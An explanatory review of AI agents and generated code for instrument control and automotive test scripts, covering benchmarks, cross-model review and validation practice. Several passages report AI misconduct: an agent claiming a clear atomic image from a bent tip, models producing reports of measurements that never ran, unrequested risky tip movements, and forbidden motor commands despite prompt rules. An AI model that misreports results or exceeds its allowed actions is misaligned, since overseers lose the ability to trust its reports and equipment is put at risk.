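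In another run, the operator deliberately bent a tip without telling the agent. The agent noticed that the current rose over smooth areas and suggested a second point of contact on the tip, but never worked out that the tip was bent. The operator could not get a good image with that tip either, so the measurements may not have contained enough information to identify the fault.

A simulated motor that always reaches its target cannot show how code handles a jam. Once a jam has happened, a team can easily add a stuck motor to the simulator and rerun the test after every change. The Cambridge code already has some protection because it reads the actual position instead of counting steps. A jam would probably stop the scan, which is much better than recording wrong coordinates.

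Johnson and Abshire (2026), in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, ran 53 tests on agents that operate a microscope made by their employer, ZEISS. From the results, they could predict fairly well how a new agent set-up would do on the same tests, but their predictions for tests left out of the data were little better than guessing. A set of simulated scans is therefore a good way to check that old functions still work after a change, but it is less useful for predicting whether an untried scan pattern will work.

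### Comparison with the hand-written system

The group already had human-written control software. Wang and colleagues compared images of molybdenum disulfide and a bacterial biofilm from the two systems and saw no loss of quality "within experimental uncertainty". The two molybdenum disulfide images used the same pixel size and time per pixel, and the biofilm images had the same 250-nanometre resolution.

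However, the older images came from earlier publications, and their molybdenum disulfide flakes were different and sat on a different base. Two different flakes can look equally sharp even if one program stretches every image by 2%. The comparison shows that the generated system works and produces images of similar quality, but could not reveal a small error in scale or position. Scanning one sample with both programs on the same day would be a much stronger test.

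Development took about three weeks, compared with many months for the hand-written system. Wang and colleagues do not report how many hours people spent on review. The team also knew from the older system what the software had to do, which a group with a new instrument would not.

The fast development also left the final version as one long Python file with duplicated code, so fixing a bug in the scan logic could mean changing the same code in several places. Wang and colleagues recommend splitting future versions into separate files, which would also make the code easier to review.

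### How independent is a second model?

Wang and colleagues used two models because, they write, "different training datasets reduce correlated hallucination errors". They did not measure this, but they cite a study of chatbots' invented references in systematic reviews and a survey of methods for combining models as support. Other researchers have since measured how often different models make the same mistake and found a large overlap.

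#### When two models write the answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models shared many errors even when they came from different companies.

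In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) found the same tendency in 38 newer models. They used file compression to measure how much the writing of each pair of models had in common. Pairs with less in common shared fewer errors, but even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would explain.

The results for code are similar. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than expected by chance, and the overlap was greater for edge cases such as the largest allowed input. Having three programs vote on each answer gave 43% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, and only 27%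 when all three programs came from the same model.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) give an example close to the Cambridge geometry. They tested 48 programs, written with coding tools and models from several companies, on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

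Many of the programs had the same geometrical error. The task was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that covers the points. All 48 programs had passed a first round of 200 random tests. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three.

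Better models may not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, while Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their sample had more distinct failures. The studies used different tasks and measures, so it is unclear whether the overlap grows or shrinks as models improve.

#### When one model reviews the other

These four studies compare answers that models produced separately, whereas in Cambridge the second model read the first one's code. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested review directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts and planted five errors in each. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together found 64 of the 150 errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 and missed 65.

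Those two reviewers found 56 and 64 errors on their own. If their chances of finding an error had been independent, together they would have found about 96:

56 + 64 − (56 × 64) / 150 ≈ 96

Adding the second model helped, but less than it would have if the two models missed errors independently. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so some of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. The figures are approximate because a program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and nobody checked the matches by hand.

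Both models missed most errors in which a document or program failed to account for the conditions where it would be used. Claude found 13% of these errors and GPT-5.4 found 26%, although each found about half of the factual errors. A timestamp that ignores the detector's lag seems closer to this kind of error than to a factual one.

A reviewer can also break working code. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review each other's solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code. Claude repaired 26 of GPT's failing programs and broke 5 working ones, which raised the share of correct programs from 71.6% to 89.7%. GPT repaired 3 of Claude's programs and broke 13, which lowered the share from 91.4% to 82.8%. The reviewer had to return a complete program, which probably encouraged needless rewriting.

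Given these results, it looks sensible to have a person settle each disagreement with the smallest possible change, as the Cambridge rule requires. A team could go further and ask the second model only for a list of objections, so that it cannot replace working code.

A disagreement between two models is useful to the person who signs because it often points to something missing from the prompt. Agreement is much weaker evidence, particularly about geometry and edge cases, where both models may have made the same mistake. It is weakest for facts missing from the prompt, such as the detector's lag, because two models that make the same guess will agree even if the guess is wrong.

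## Generated code compared with fixed instrument functions

The Cambridge team needed so many checks because any line of new code could be wrong. Engineers can avoid part of this work by giving the model less to write. They prepare and test a library of functions for their instruments, and the model may only choose which functions to call and with what values. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Scalable and Robust Optical Systems Control*, compared this approach with freshly generated code on real fibre-optic equipment. (Zehao Wang of Duke University, their first author, is not the Wang of the Cambridge paper.)

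### AgentOptics and its 64 functions

The Duke system, AgentOptics, has 64 functions for eight devices. The devices include a transceiver that sends and receives data as light, an optical spectrum analyser that measures the power at each wavelength, and switches that route light between fibres. A typical function does one small job, such as setting the analyser's start wavelength.

The user types a request in ordinary English. The model reads short descriptions of the devices, picks the ones the request requires and receives a list of their functions. It then outputs the name of a function and a value for each parameter. Software on the device side checks the values, sends the device's own commands and returns the result. The model then calls another function or answers the user. The model and the device software communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for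 connecting models to outside tools.

The model never sends text to an instrument, so it cannot send an invented command like the one in the regulator script. The software can also reject a dangerous value before it reaches the hardware.

### Thirty tasks in 410 versions

The benchmark starts from 30 basic tasks on four of the eight devices. Ten tasks need one action, ten need two and ten need three. Wang and colleagues then varied the wording to make 410 versions:

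| Variant | Example | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Adjust" the transceiver's output power instead of "set" it | 150 |
| Irrelevant addition | A remark that the bench mat has a curled corner | 150 |
| Chain | Set the power and then read it, in one sentence | 50 |
| Faulty request | No power value, or an absurd one of −100 dBm (a ten-billionth of a milliwatt) | 30 |
| Role | The user first tells the model to act as a service provider | 30 |

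The team wrote control scripts by hand, checked them on the devices, and used them as the test oracle. A task counted as a success only if the hardware behaved as it had under the hand-written script. The researchers themselves inspected every failure and a sample of the successes. Each model attempted each task only once, so the results do not show how much a model's performance varies from run to run.

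### What the 50% and 55% refer to

With the fixed functions, four online models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) averaged 98.8%. Five small models running on a local server averaged 65.4%. Llama-3.2-3B lowered that average by solving only 7.1% of the tasks, mostly because it produced no usable function call. The other four local models averaged 80%. In an earlier version of the paper, which used different models, the online and local averages were 99.0% and 87.7%.

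For generated code, Wang and colleagues give a maximum of 50% in one place and 55% in another. The results by task length explain the difference:

| Set-up | One action (160 tasks) | Two actions (150) | Three actions (100) | All 410 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed functions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8% | 100% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Fixed functions, Gemma-4-12B (local) | 87.5% | 98.0% | 58.0% | 84.1% |
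| Generated code, CodeLlama-7B (local, fine-tuned) | 71.3% | 55.3% | 8.0% | 50.0% |
| Generated code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | at most 20% | at most 20% | at most 20% | at most 20% |

CodeLlama solved 114, 83 and 8 tasks, which makes 205 of 410, or exactly half. The 55% applies only to its two-action tasks.

Faulty requests were the hardest for models with fixed functions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed only three tasks with fixed functions, two of them among the 30 faulty requests. The Gemma models handled between 17% and 47% of these requests correctly, and Claude handled none correctly when it generated code. This matters for validation because written requirements often have gaps. If a requirement omits the load current, the model should ask for it rather than choose a plausible value.

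### How fair the comparison was

In some ways the comparison favoured generated code. Claude received either the manufacturers' manuals or the source code behind the 64 functions, so it could copy the same working device commands that the functions used. The team had also fine-tuned CodeLlama on the 30 basic tasks used to make the benchmark, so its training data included a solution to each.

However, the models that generated code apparently had only one attempt. Wang and colleagues describe no step in which the model received the error message and tried again, whereas a model with fixed functions received each result before its next call. The faulty programs had missing quotation marks, imports of libraries that do not exist and calls to misspelt functions such as `get_powower`. A chatbot's user or a coding agent would normally correct such errors in the next round. A score of 20% is also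 surprisingly low for a model with the working source code in its prompt. The score covers only first drafts, and current coding agents would probably do far better.

The benchmark also contained only tasks that the 64 functions could perform, so it didn't test the main advantage of generated code, which is that it can do things nobody prepared for. The comparison leaves out the time people spent writing and testing the functions. The results are good evidence that models can use a prepared library reliably, but poor evidence of the size of the gap between the two approaches today.

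### Errors that raise no alarm

The two approaches also fail differently. Syntax errors, missing functions and missing libraries, all of which stop a program, made up 47% of the failures with generated code. With fixed functions, 89% of the failures were calls to the wrong function and 11% were missing calls. Some of the wrong calls named functions that did not exist, so the software could reject them, but others named valid functions. In one case, the user asked for a start wavelength of 1,545 nanometres and the model called the function that sets the centre wavelength.

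Suppose a test looks for stray light between 1,545 and 1,555 nanometres, but the generated code passes 1,545 to the function that sets the sweep's centre instead of the one that sets its start. A sweep of the same width then runs from 1,540 to 1,550, so it misses a stray signal at 1,552 and the device under test passes. The parameter check does not catch the mistake because 1,545 is a sensible value for either function. A fixed library greatly reduces the number of errors, but the remaining ones are more likely to cause a false pass.

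### What is left to review

A library for the regulator test could switch on remote sensing inside the function that reads the voltage. The engineer would test that function once with the known-good and known-bad regulators, and no model could leave the setting out afterwards. The generated part of the test would shrink to three lines:

```python
set_load(current_A=1.0)
wait_until_stable(tolerance_V=0.001, seconds=5)
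read_output_voltage()
```

Someone still has to read the model's calls to fixed instrument functions. If the model puts the voltage reading too early, the script measures the regulator chip before it has warmed up. If the model sets the load current to 0.1 amperes instead of 1.0, the script tests the regulator under a lighter load than intended, and the software accepts the value because other tests use it.

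Larger functions leave less to check. A single function called `measure_under_load` could set the current, wait and read the voltage, so the model would only have to supply the current. Similarly, AgentOptics stabilises the polarisation of light in a fibre with one function that repeatedly measures the light and adjusts the controller, taking about a quarter of a second per round. The model supplies only the target and the stopping point. But engineers who write larger functions must foresee more of what a test will need.

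Models are also worse at choosing the right function call than at writing it correctly. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) describes a test of nine models on atomic layer deposition, which builds thin films from alternating doses of two chemicals. The models had a small set of functions for running the reactor. They scored 0.96 out of 1 on average when the request named the chemicals, as in "Grow ten cycles of TMA/water". The average fell to 0.82 when the request named only the desired material, alumina, and the model had to work out which chemicals to use. GPT-4o dropped from 1.0 to 0.72, while the best model, o3, dropped only to 0.96. The models did worse on rare processes and on counterintuitive ones, such as using an oxidising chemical to grow a pure metal.

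A reviewer should therefore spend less time checking whether a call is well formed and more time checking whether it fits the requirement. Unusual tests deserve the most attention because the model's training data probably included few like them.

### When a model writes the library

Wang and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to write instrument functions. They gave it the existing control code for the spectrum analyser, a finished set of functions for another device as a template, and instructions on the format and parameter checks. The model wrote a small group of wavelength functions. After filling in the network address and login details, the team successfully used the functions to change and read back settings on the real analyser.

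This raises the review problem again, and an error does more harm here because it affects every test that uses the library function. Reading back a setting is a weak check when the same model wrote the functions that set and read it. If one adds half a nanometre by mistake and the other subtracts it, the user sees the expected number while the analyser sweeps the wrong range. Measuring a laser of known wavelength would expose the error because the wavelength is known independently of the code. The regulator's reference units need a separate calibrated meter for the same reason.

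Thorough review is better suited to a library than to a stream of new scripts. At half an hour per function, reviewing 64 functions would take 32 hours. Reading 410 generated scripts at ten minutes each would take about 68 hours, and the next 410 would take another 68. The trial covered too few functions to show how often a model gets one wrong, and Wang and colleagues do not report how long they spent checking.

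### Agents that choose as they measure

Some measurements have no finished list of calls to review before they run. In another AgentOptics trial, the user described a fibre link, set a starting power of −10 dBm, and asked for the transmitter power that gave the fewest data errors without disturbing an existing channel. The model chose to raise the power in steps of 2 dB, reading the error rate as it went. A reviewer could not have checked this procedure beforehand, but could ask afterwards whether the steps were fine enough, since the best setting might lie between two of them.

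#### The atomic force microscope

An early study of such agents, *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025), tested four models on an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a very fine tip. Each model attempted each of 100 tasks three times. The agent wrote Python code, ran it on the microscope and had up to 20 attempts to repair it.

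GPT-4o did best and failed 29% of its 300 runs:

| Cause of failure | Share of all runs |
|---|---|
| Faulty code | 21.7% |
| Not keeping to the instructions | 5.7% |
| Passing the task to the wrong sub-agent | 1.3% |
| Choosing the wrong tool | 0.3% |

The other models failed between 52% and 67% of their runs. All four models are now old, so these rates are mainly of historical interest. The failures to follow instructions still matter because some of them came with working code. When asked only to change the cantilever, the arm that carries the tip, GPT-4o also made potentially risky tip movements. In some cases the final result was correct despite the extra actions, so a reviewer who checked only the result would have missed them.

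Mandal and colleagues decided against having a person approve risky actions, because waiting for approval would slow the system down. Instead, they kept the agent from seeing the documentation for critical operations such as laser alignment. This is weaker protection than a fixed library, because a model that writes its own Python might guess a function's name without its documentation.

#### From permission to a final inspection

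Cheng and colleagues, whose agents encountered the jammed motor, did require the agent to ask permission before acting while an operator taught it to sharpen the tip of a tunnelling microscope. Later it could work more freely. In what the researchers call the graduation run, the operator still had to send two messages and also corrected how the agent shook the tip against the surface. The agent had ramped gradually to the chosen amplitude, which made each shake far longer than planned, and this was not obvious from its readings.

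After this training, two agents reached a usable tip with only a starting prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol took 71 minutes, and Claude Opus 5, whose prompt mentioned the jammed motor, took 116 minutes. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini received the same prompt as Opus and failed.

Other controls replaced approval of each action. The agent could read a value, set it, ramp it or start a named action, but only for items on a list the operator had prepared, and software checked every call against that list. The operator had disabled the agent's control of the motor's drive voltage for safety, although the microscope's software could change it. After each change, the software took the measurements linked to that action and logged them with the command.

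A human expert then judged the finished tip from the raw images rather than the agent's report. This was sensible because, with the bent tip, the agent had reported a clear image of the sample's atoms and the operator had rejected the claim.

The expert could make this judgement because the sample's atoms form a known pattern that a good tip should show clearly. Most validation measurements have no known result to compare with. Nobody knows in advance whether a regulator will deliver 3.32 or 3.34 volts, so the reading alone cannot show whether the agent measured it properly. This is another reason to let the agent prepare the instrument but have a frozen script take the validation readings.

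#### Turning exploration into a script

Anthropic is developing the Model Hardware Standard, which supports this division of work. It gives instruments a common set of read and write functions, and a file that describes the device's capabilities and safety limits for the agent. The company released it as a research preview on 27 August 2026 (Forlini, 2026, in Fortune). In one trial, Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and watched the beam through a camera until it had learned how the adjustments worked. It then wrote a fixed script that aligned the laser with a single command. An engineer can read and test such a script, then freeze it.

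Freezing a procedure matters because an agent may not work the same way twice. Yanguas-Gil describes agents that had to find the shortest chemical doses that still gave full film growth in a simulated reactor. They almost always reported success, and the growth was close to its maximum. But over ten runs from the same starting point, they settled on noticeably different dose times. If a laboratory had an agent redo the procedure for every batch, it could not easily tell whether a change in the results came from the product or from the agent's method.

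Any misunderstanding the agent had while exploring also carries over into the script. Anthropic acknowledges that its models still need expert oversight of physical work. When the biotechnology company Genentech tried the standard on protein samples, its researchers had to explain to Claude that the errors came from foam in the samples, not a software bug.

### Confirming that a measurement took place

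If an agent both runs a measurement and writes the report, a reviewer also has to make sure the measurement happened. *APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago where the team's agent analyses detector data. When asked to compare two calibrations, models returned a complete report with a table of detector positions, file sizes and a verdict that two files were identical, although no command had run and the files did not exist. One possible cause was the gateway between the models and the laboratory's software, which could drop a function call without reporting it.

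Prompting can't prevent dropped calls, so the team added a deterministic check. If the model's answer contains a function call but nothing has run, the software withholds the answer and makes the model try again. After repeated failures, it tells the user that nothing ran. As described, the check only works if the model attempts a call, so it might not stop a reading the model made up without attempting one.

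A stricter rule for test reports would have software copy every number from the instrument log, so that the model never writes a result itself. The sleep current of 42 microamperes would then appear with the command, the meter's reply and the time. A short program could also reject any line in the report without a matching log entry.

Tripathi and colleagues also compared enforcing safety rules in code with stating them in a prompt. They gave four models 50 dangerous or contradictory motor requests each, using a simulated controller. With the rules only in the prompt, 15 of the 200 trials led to a forbidden command, mostly a very large move or a target out of range. When code checked each command before sending it, none did. That is expected, since the code blocks exactly these commands, but the 15 violations are a good reason not to rely on a prompt for limits that software can enforce.

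Proving that a step ran does not prove that its result is right. Tripathi and colleagues give the example of fitting a crystal structure to X-ray data, where the program can report success while returning almost the same value it started with. On a test bench, a current measurement could run exactly as logged and still read zero because of a loose wire.

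## Scripts for vehicle test benches

Carmakers need far more test scripts than research laboratories do. According to the trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International, a modern car contains up to 150 control units, and a single unit can require tens of thousands of test cases. Engineers usually describe a test in words first, often before the software exists. Once they know the signal names, they turn the description into a script for the hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) bench.

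Writing the script is largely translation, and vehicle makers have used language models for it in two ways. Stellantis and Mercedes-Benz have tried using a model to draft the script for an engineer to review. Volvo automated the whole process for one of its truck systems, from reading the documentation to reporting the results.

### Drafts from written test steps

The carmaker Stellantis worked with McMaster University and the University of Bergamo. *Can Generative AI Produce Test Cases?* (Wynn-Williams, Tyrrell and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stellantis engineers write test steps in an IBM test-management tool and then build the scripts in ecu.test, which runs them on the bench.

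One example tests a car's start button in three written steps: set whether the key fob is present, press the button and check the start command. The script has five lines:

```
WRITE(KeyPresence.EnableOverride, 1)
WRITE(KeyPresence.OverrideValue, KEY_PRESENCE)
WRITE(RunStartButtonSts.EnableOverride, 1)
WRITE(RunStartButtonSts.OverrideValue, 1)
READ(IGN_RUN.StartCmd, EXPECTED_SIGNAL)
```

`KEY_PRESENCE` and `EXPECTED_SIGNAL` are parameters, so engineers can run the same script with and without the key. Setting a value takes two lines because the simulated car normally controls it, so the script has to switch on an override first. The written steps don't mention overrides. They also use the name `StartCommand` for the last signal, which is named `StartCmd` on the bench.

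The script language has only a few instructions: write, read and check, wait, loop, and call a subroutine. The hard part is choosing the right signals and values, as with the 64 functions of AgentOptics. Each prompt contained the rules of the language, four worked examples, one written step, and a list of the signals and parameters needed for that step.

Stellantis did not allow its test data to leave a secured network, so the researchers used ten open models of about 7 billion parameters, which could run on two graphics cards on site. These models were small even then, and far better ones exist now.

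#### Three ways to score a draft

The researchers compared the models' output with the engineers' own instructions for 200 written steps. CodeGemma-7B, a model trained for code, did best:

| Measure | What counts | Best set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Identical to the engineer's instructions | 49.5% of steps |
| Line match | The same lines in any order | 64.5% of steps |
| ChrF | Short runs of characters that the two texts share | 93.4 out of 100 on average |

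Exact match rejects a draft that puts two settings in a different order, even when the order doesn't matter. Line match ignores order, so it accepts a draft that presses the button before setting the key, which is a different test. The share of correct drafts probably lies between the two scores, although both measures reject a correct draft that uses different lines, such as a call to a subroutine.

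These figures are for single steps, and the original tests averaged 10.6 steps each. If every step had a 64.5% chance of being right, independently of the others, a whole test would be right about 1% of the time:

0.645^10.6 ≈ 0.01

The real figure may be better, because the researchers removed repeated steps from the data, and a model that gets a common step right will probably get it right every time. Still, an engineer should expect to correct something in almost every complete script from these models.

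#### A wrong script that looks right

Wynn-Williams and colleagues suggest that the incorrect drafts could be a useful starting point because they closely resemble the engineers' scripts. This resemblance saves typing but makes the drafts harder to review.

Suppose a model gets the button step right except for the last digit and writes `WRITE(RunStartButtonSts.OverrideValue, 0)`. The ChrF score for that step is still about 98, but the script doesn't press the button. The test without the key passes if the car doesn't start, so it would pass even a faulty car that starts without a key when the button is pressed.

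A reviewer can easily overlook one zero among familiar lines. A garbled draft would be safer, because the bench would reject it or the engineer would rewrite it. Running the script with the key present also exposes the mistake, because the car should start but doesn't. The known-good regulator served the same purpose.

#### One unnecessary signal

The 49.5% also depends on an ideal list of signals, which the researchers took from the engineers' finished scripts. Nobody has that list for a new test, so they added items the step did not need:

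| Unnecessary items in the list | Exact match | Line match | ChrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 64.5% | 93.4 |
| One | 20.5% | 24.5% | 87.8 |
| Three | 21.0% | 25.5% | 84.4 |
| A third of the list | 28.5% | 33.0% | 88.2 |
| Two thirds of the list | 20.5% | 24.5% | 77.4 |
| About ten for every item needed | 12.0% | 12.5% | 69.0 |

A single unnecessary item in the list more than halved the exact matches. The models did somewhat better when a third of the list was unnecessary. The researchers could not explain this, and with 200 steps the difference could be chance. One extra item lowered the ChrF score much less than the exact matches, so the additional errors were mostly the kind that still look right.

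#### The engineers' scripts had gaps too

The engineers' scripts, which were still under development, were an imperfect test oracle. Some contained instructions the written steps did not mention, and others left out part of the described behaviour. Some descriptions named a constant without giving its value because the engineer could look it up. The researchers fixed these inconsistencies before scoring the models.

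The scores therefore apply to tidier descriptions than a model would receive in daily work. A reviewer who compares a draft with the written steps would also miss anything the engineer knew but did not write down. One low-effort use of a model would be to generate a script for a test that already has a hand-written one and have someone investigate each difference, since some of the mistakes will be in the hand-written script.

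### Seventy minutes against forty

Hitachi and the car-parts maker Astemo measured time in a 2025 study, *Acceleration of Automotive Software Development by Retrieval Augmented Integration Test Script Generation* (Mizoguchi, Yoshimura and colleagues). They had a model write nine scripts for a board with a two-core automotive processor. The scripts control a hardware debugger, which can stop the processor at a chosen function and show the contents of its memory.

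The model received extracts from the debugger's manual, along with notes on practices the manual doesn't cover, such as stopping at a function by name. The researchers wrote the opening lines that connect a script to the board, and the model continued from there. All nine scripts ran on the hardware.

Experienced engineers needed 70 minutes to run the nine tests by hand, operating the debugger step by step. With generated scripts, the tests took 40 minutes in total, 43% less. The longest test fell from 14 minutes to 6, but two took as long as before.

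The comparison is therefore with running tests by hand, and it doesn't show how much time a model saves someone who would have written a script anyway. The researchers give 40 minutes for generating and running scripts, but a footnote limits the comparison to test execution, so it is unclear how much of the generation time that figure includes. They don't report how long it took to review the scripts or to prepare the notes and opening lines.

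The longest script that Mizoguchi and colleagues print stops the processor at several functions, waits five seconds and saves a screenshot. It does not compare anything with an expected value, so someone also has to judge the result. They leave script correctness, test coverage and maintainability to later work, although they consider reliability, accuracy and maintainability a bigger problem than working time in safety-critical projects.

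### From a fifth of tests to most of them

An early trial at Volvo Trucks shows how hard HIL scripts were for general coding assistants. In *AI-based Automotive Test Case Generation*, Karlsson, Lindmaa and colleagues had GitHub Copilot write tests for the company's own test framework. When the automated build system ran the tests, 23% passed in the first round and 36% in the second. A pass shows that a test runs and that the product behaves as the test expects, but not that the test would fail a faulty product.

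Recent results are much better. *APITestGenie* (2026) reports valid scripts for 89% of an automotive company's requirements within three attempts and without manual editing. Those scripts test web interfaces, which are better documented than most HIL benches.

*Req2Road* (Zyberaj, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which Mercedes-Benz and two German universities used AI models to write tests for a function that detects a child left alone in a parked car. The function first alerts the driver, then uses lights, horn and air conditioning, and finally calls the emergency services. The models turned 36 written requirements and a flowchart into structured scenarios in ordinary words, chose the matching vehicle signals and wrote the Python test code. People reviewed each stage.

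The generated scenarios for 32 of the 36 requirements (also 89%) could run without changes. The other four needed corrections, mostly because the requirement was vague about an unusual case or contained an "or" without listing every option. The team ran the air-conditioning test in simulation and then in a real car, changing only the connection settings. In the car, a dummy in the child seat vibrated and played recorded crying, and the car raised the cabin temperature from 18 to 22 °C, as intended.

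Choosing signals from a long list was still difficult. GPT-4o mini found all four correct signals in a list of 16, but in the full catalogue of 982 it found only two and also picked four wrong ones. The team therefore used a search program to shorten the list first. *Smarter, not Bigger* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar search assistant at Volvo Cars, where requirements, signal definitions and old test sequences are kept in separate tools and inconsistent formats. The Stellantis method would need a search like this to supply the ideal list.

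GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 all produced correct code within three attempts for scenarios based on one or two requirements, but only GPT-4.1 did so for scenarios that combined three. Its lead over GPT-5 probably reflects the small number of scenarios more than a real advantage, and current models are stronger than all three of these.

#### The minutes spent on review

Zyberaj and colleagues are unusual in reporting review times:

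| Item reviewed | Time |
|---|---|
| Scenario wording | 1–5 minutes per requirement |
| Choice of signals | 1–3 minutes per scenario |
| Code and expected results, including corrections | 5–20 minutes per scenario |

With one scenario for each of the 36 requirements, this comes to between 4 and 17 hours. Most of that time goes to the code and expected results, even though the scenarios and signals have already been reviewed. The reviewers needed to know the child-detection system, the signal names and Python.

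The researchers did not measure whether the tests find faults, and they warn that a test can run without errors even if its checks are weak or an expected value is wrong. They plan to seed faults such as a reversed threshold, a shifted time limit or a missing alarm stage. They also want a person to approve every test that affects a release.

Separating the stages makes this review easier because an engineer can correct a wrong signal in a short list before it is repeated across a hundred lines of code. *Req2Road* separates them, and a Chalmers University thesis, *Automatic Generation of vTESTstudio Test Cases from Natural Language Requirements*, recommends doing so after a smaller trial in which human review also remained necessary.

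### Tests that introduce faults

Some HIL tests use fault injection, which means causing a fault on purpose. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road-vehicle electronics, recommends this practice. The bench might delay a sensor's signal or freeze it at one value while the engineer checks whether the car stays safe.

*LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch, 2025) used language models to select which of five sensors should fail, based on safety requirements. The best model, GPT-4o, reached an F1 score of 97.5%. F1 combines the share of a model's selections that were correct with the share of all correct selections that it made. A test engineer still decided when each fault should occur.

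That decision can determine whether a car passes. When the researchers delayed the accelerator-pedal signal on a real HIL bench, the simulated car tolerated the delay for the first 120 seconds. Between 175 and 375 seconds, its engine speed deviated unacceptably from a normal run. A test that ended after two minutes would have passed the car, even though the model had chosen the right sensor.

In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) had a model write complete tests for a self-driving system. An engineer supplies a traffic scenario and the type, timing and severity of a fault, and the model returns a program for the simulator. They first had the model correct its tests using feedback from the bench and comparisons with hand-made tests, then trained it on 600 corrected examples.

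For one of the two driving systems, 68% of the untrained model's programs compiled and 81% of those ran to the end, or about 55% of all programs. After training, 96% compiled and 93% of those ran to the end, or about 89% overall. In normal use, however, the programs are no longer compared with hand-made tests and are checked only for syntax and compilation. A program can pass these checks without ever triggering the fault, in which case the car drives normally and the test passes. The bench should therefore also confirm from its logs that the fault occurred.

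In both the generated and the hand-made tests, losing camera images affected overtaking more than following another car, but the exact values differed. With 10% of the images missing, the car completed 54.6% of overtaking runs in the hand-made tests and 62.3% in the generated ones. If the pass mark were 60%, the car would fail the hand-made tests and pass the generated ones. Generated tests like these are useful for finding weak points, but a team should compare them with hand-made tests before using them to decide whether a car passes.

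Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that preparation falls from 12 hours to 10 minutes per type of fault. Each run still occupies the bench for 12 minutes, so for 1,000 runs and 20 types of fault the totals are:

by hand: 1,000 × 0.2 + 20 × 12 = 440 hours

with the model: 1,000 × 0.2 + 20 × 1/6 ≈ 203 hours

Preparation becomes 72 times faster, but the whole campaign only about twice as fast. These figures are based on estimated rather than measured times, and they exclude review. If an engineer spent an hour reviewing the tests for each type of fault, the total would rise only to 223 hours, so skipping the review would save very little time.

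### Volvo automates the whole process

Volvo Group's trucks contain a web server called SPAPI, through which apps on a tablet can read the truck's speed or change the cabin climate. Each of these functions is an API, a defined way for one program to make requests of another. Two to three engineers worked full-time on testing the APIs, spending most of their time looking up information in documents from different teams.

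Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Automating a Complete Software Test Process Using LLMs*, describe SPAPI-Tester, which took over this work. (Shuai Wang of Chalmers University of Technology, the first author, is neither the Cambridge nor the Duke Wang.) The system keeps the order in which the engineers worked:

1. A parser and a model read the API's documentation and list its properties and permitted values.
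2. The model matches each property to a signal on the CAN bus, the network that connects a vehicle's control units, and then to an entry in the virtual vehicle, a program that stands in for the truck on the test rig.
3. The model chooses test values that fit the units, ranges and dependencies between properties.
4. Ordinary software inserts these values into fixed templates, runs the tests and writes a report.

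As in AgentOptics, the model supplies only names and values and never writes the code itself.

#### One setting with two numbers

Suppose an app sets the air conditioning to ECONOMY. The code for ECONOMY might be 1 in the CAN table and 2 in the virtual vehicle's table. The test sends ECONOMY to the server, which should put a 1 on the network. The test then checks that the virtual vehicle's value has changed to 2.

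If the model matches ECONOMY to the wrong number in the virtual vehicle's table, a correct server fails the test and a developer investigates. But if the server contains the same mix-up, the test passes when it should fail. For example, both might use the code for STANDARD when an app requests ECONOMY.

Many names differ between tables, so one might use `standard` and another `STD`, or `OFF` and `NOT_ON`. Speeds can be in kilometres per hour or metres per second, and a single alarm time can correspond to separate signals for hours and minutes. The testers had learned many of these equivalents over the years without writing them down.

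Some API values correspond to several CAN signal values. An alarm, for example, counts as active in the API if its CAN signal is Active, Ringing or Snoozed. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the model keeps only the first of two alternatives. If it did the same with the alarm, the test would cover only Active and would pass a server that wrongly reports a snoozed alarm as off.

#### Testing each judgement separately

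Because the steps stayed separate, the researchers could measure most of the replaced human judgements one at a time. They used four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1:

| Judgement that engineers used to make | Test material | Share of the model's answers that were right | Share of the right answers that it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which names and values mean the same | 100 examples | 94–96% | 77–80% |
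| Which units apply | 200 examples | 95–98% | 59–70% |
| Which properties and values to test | Experts' tests for 12 APIs | 97–98% | 73–85% |

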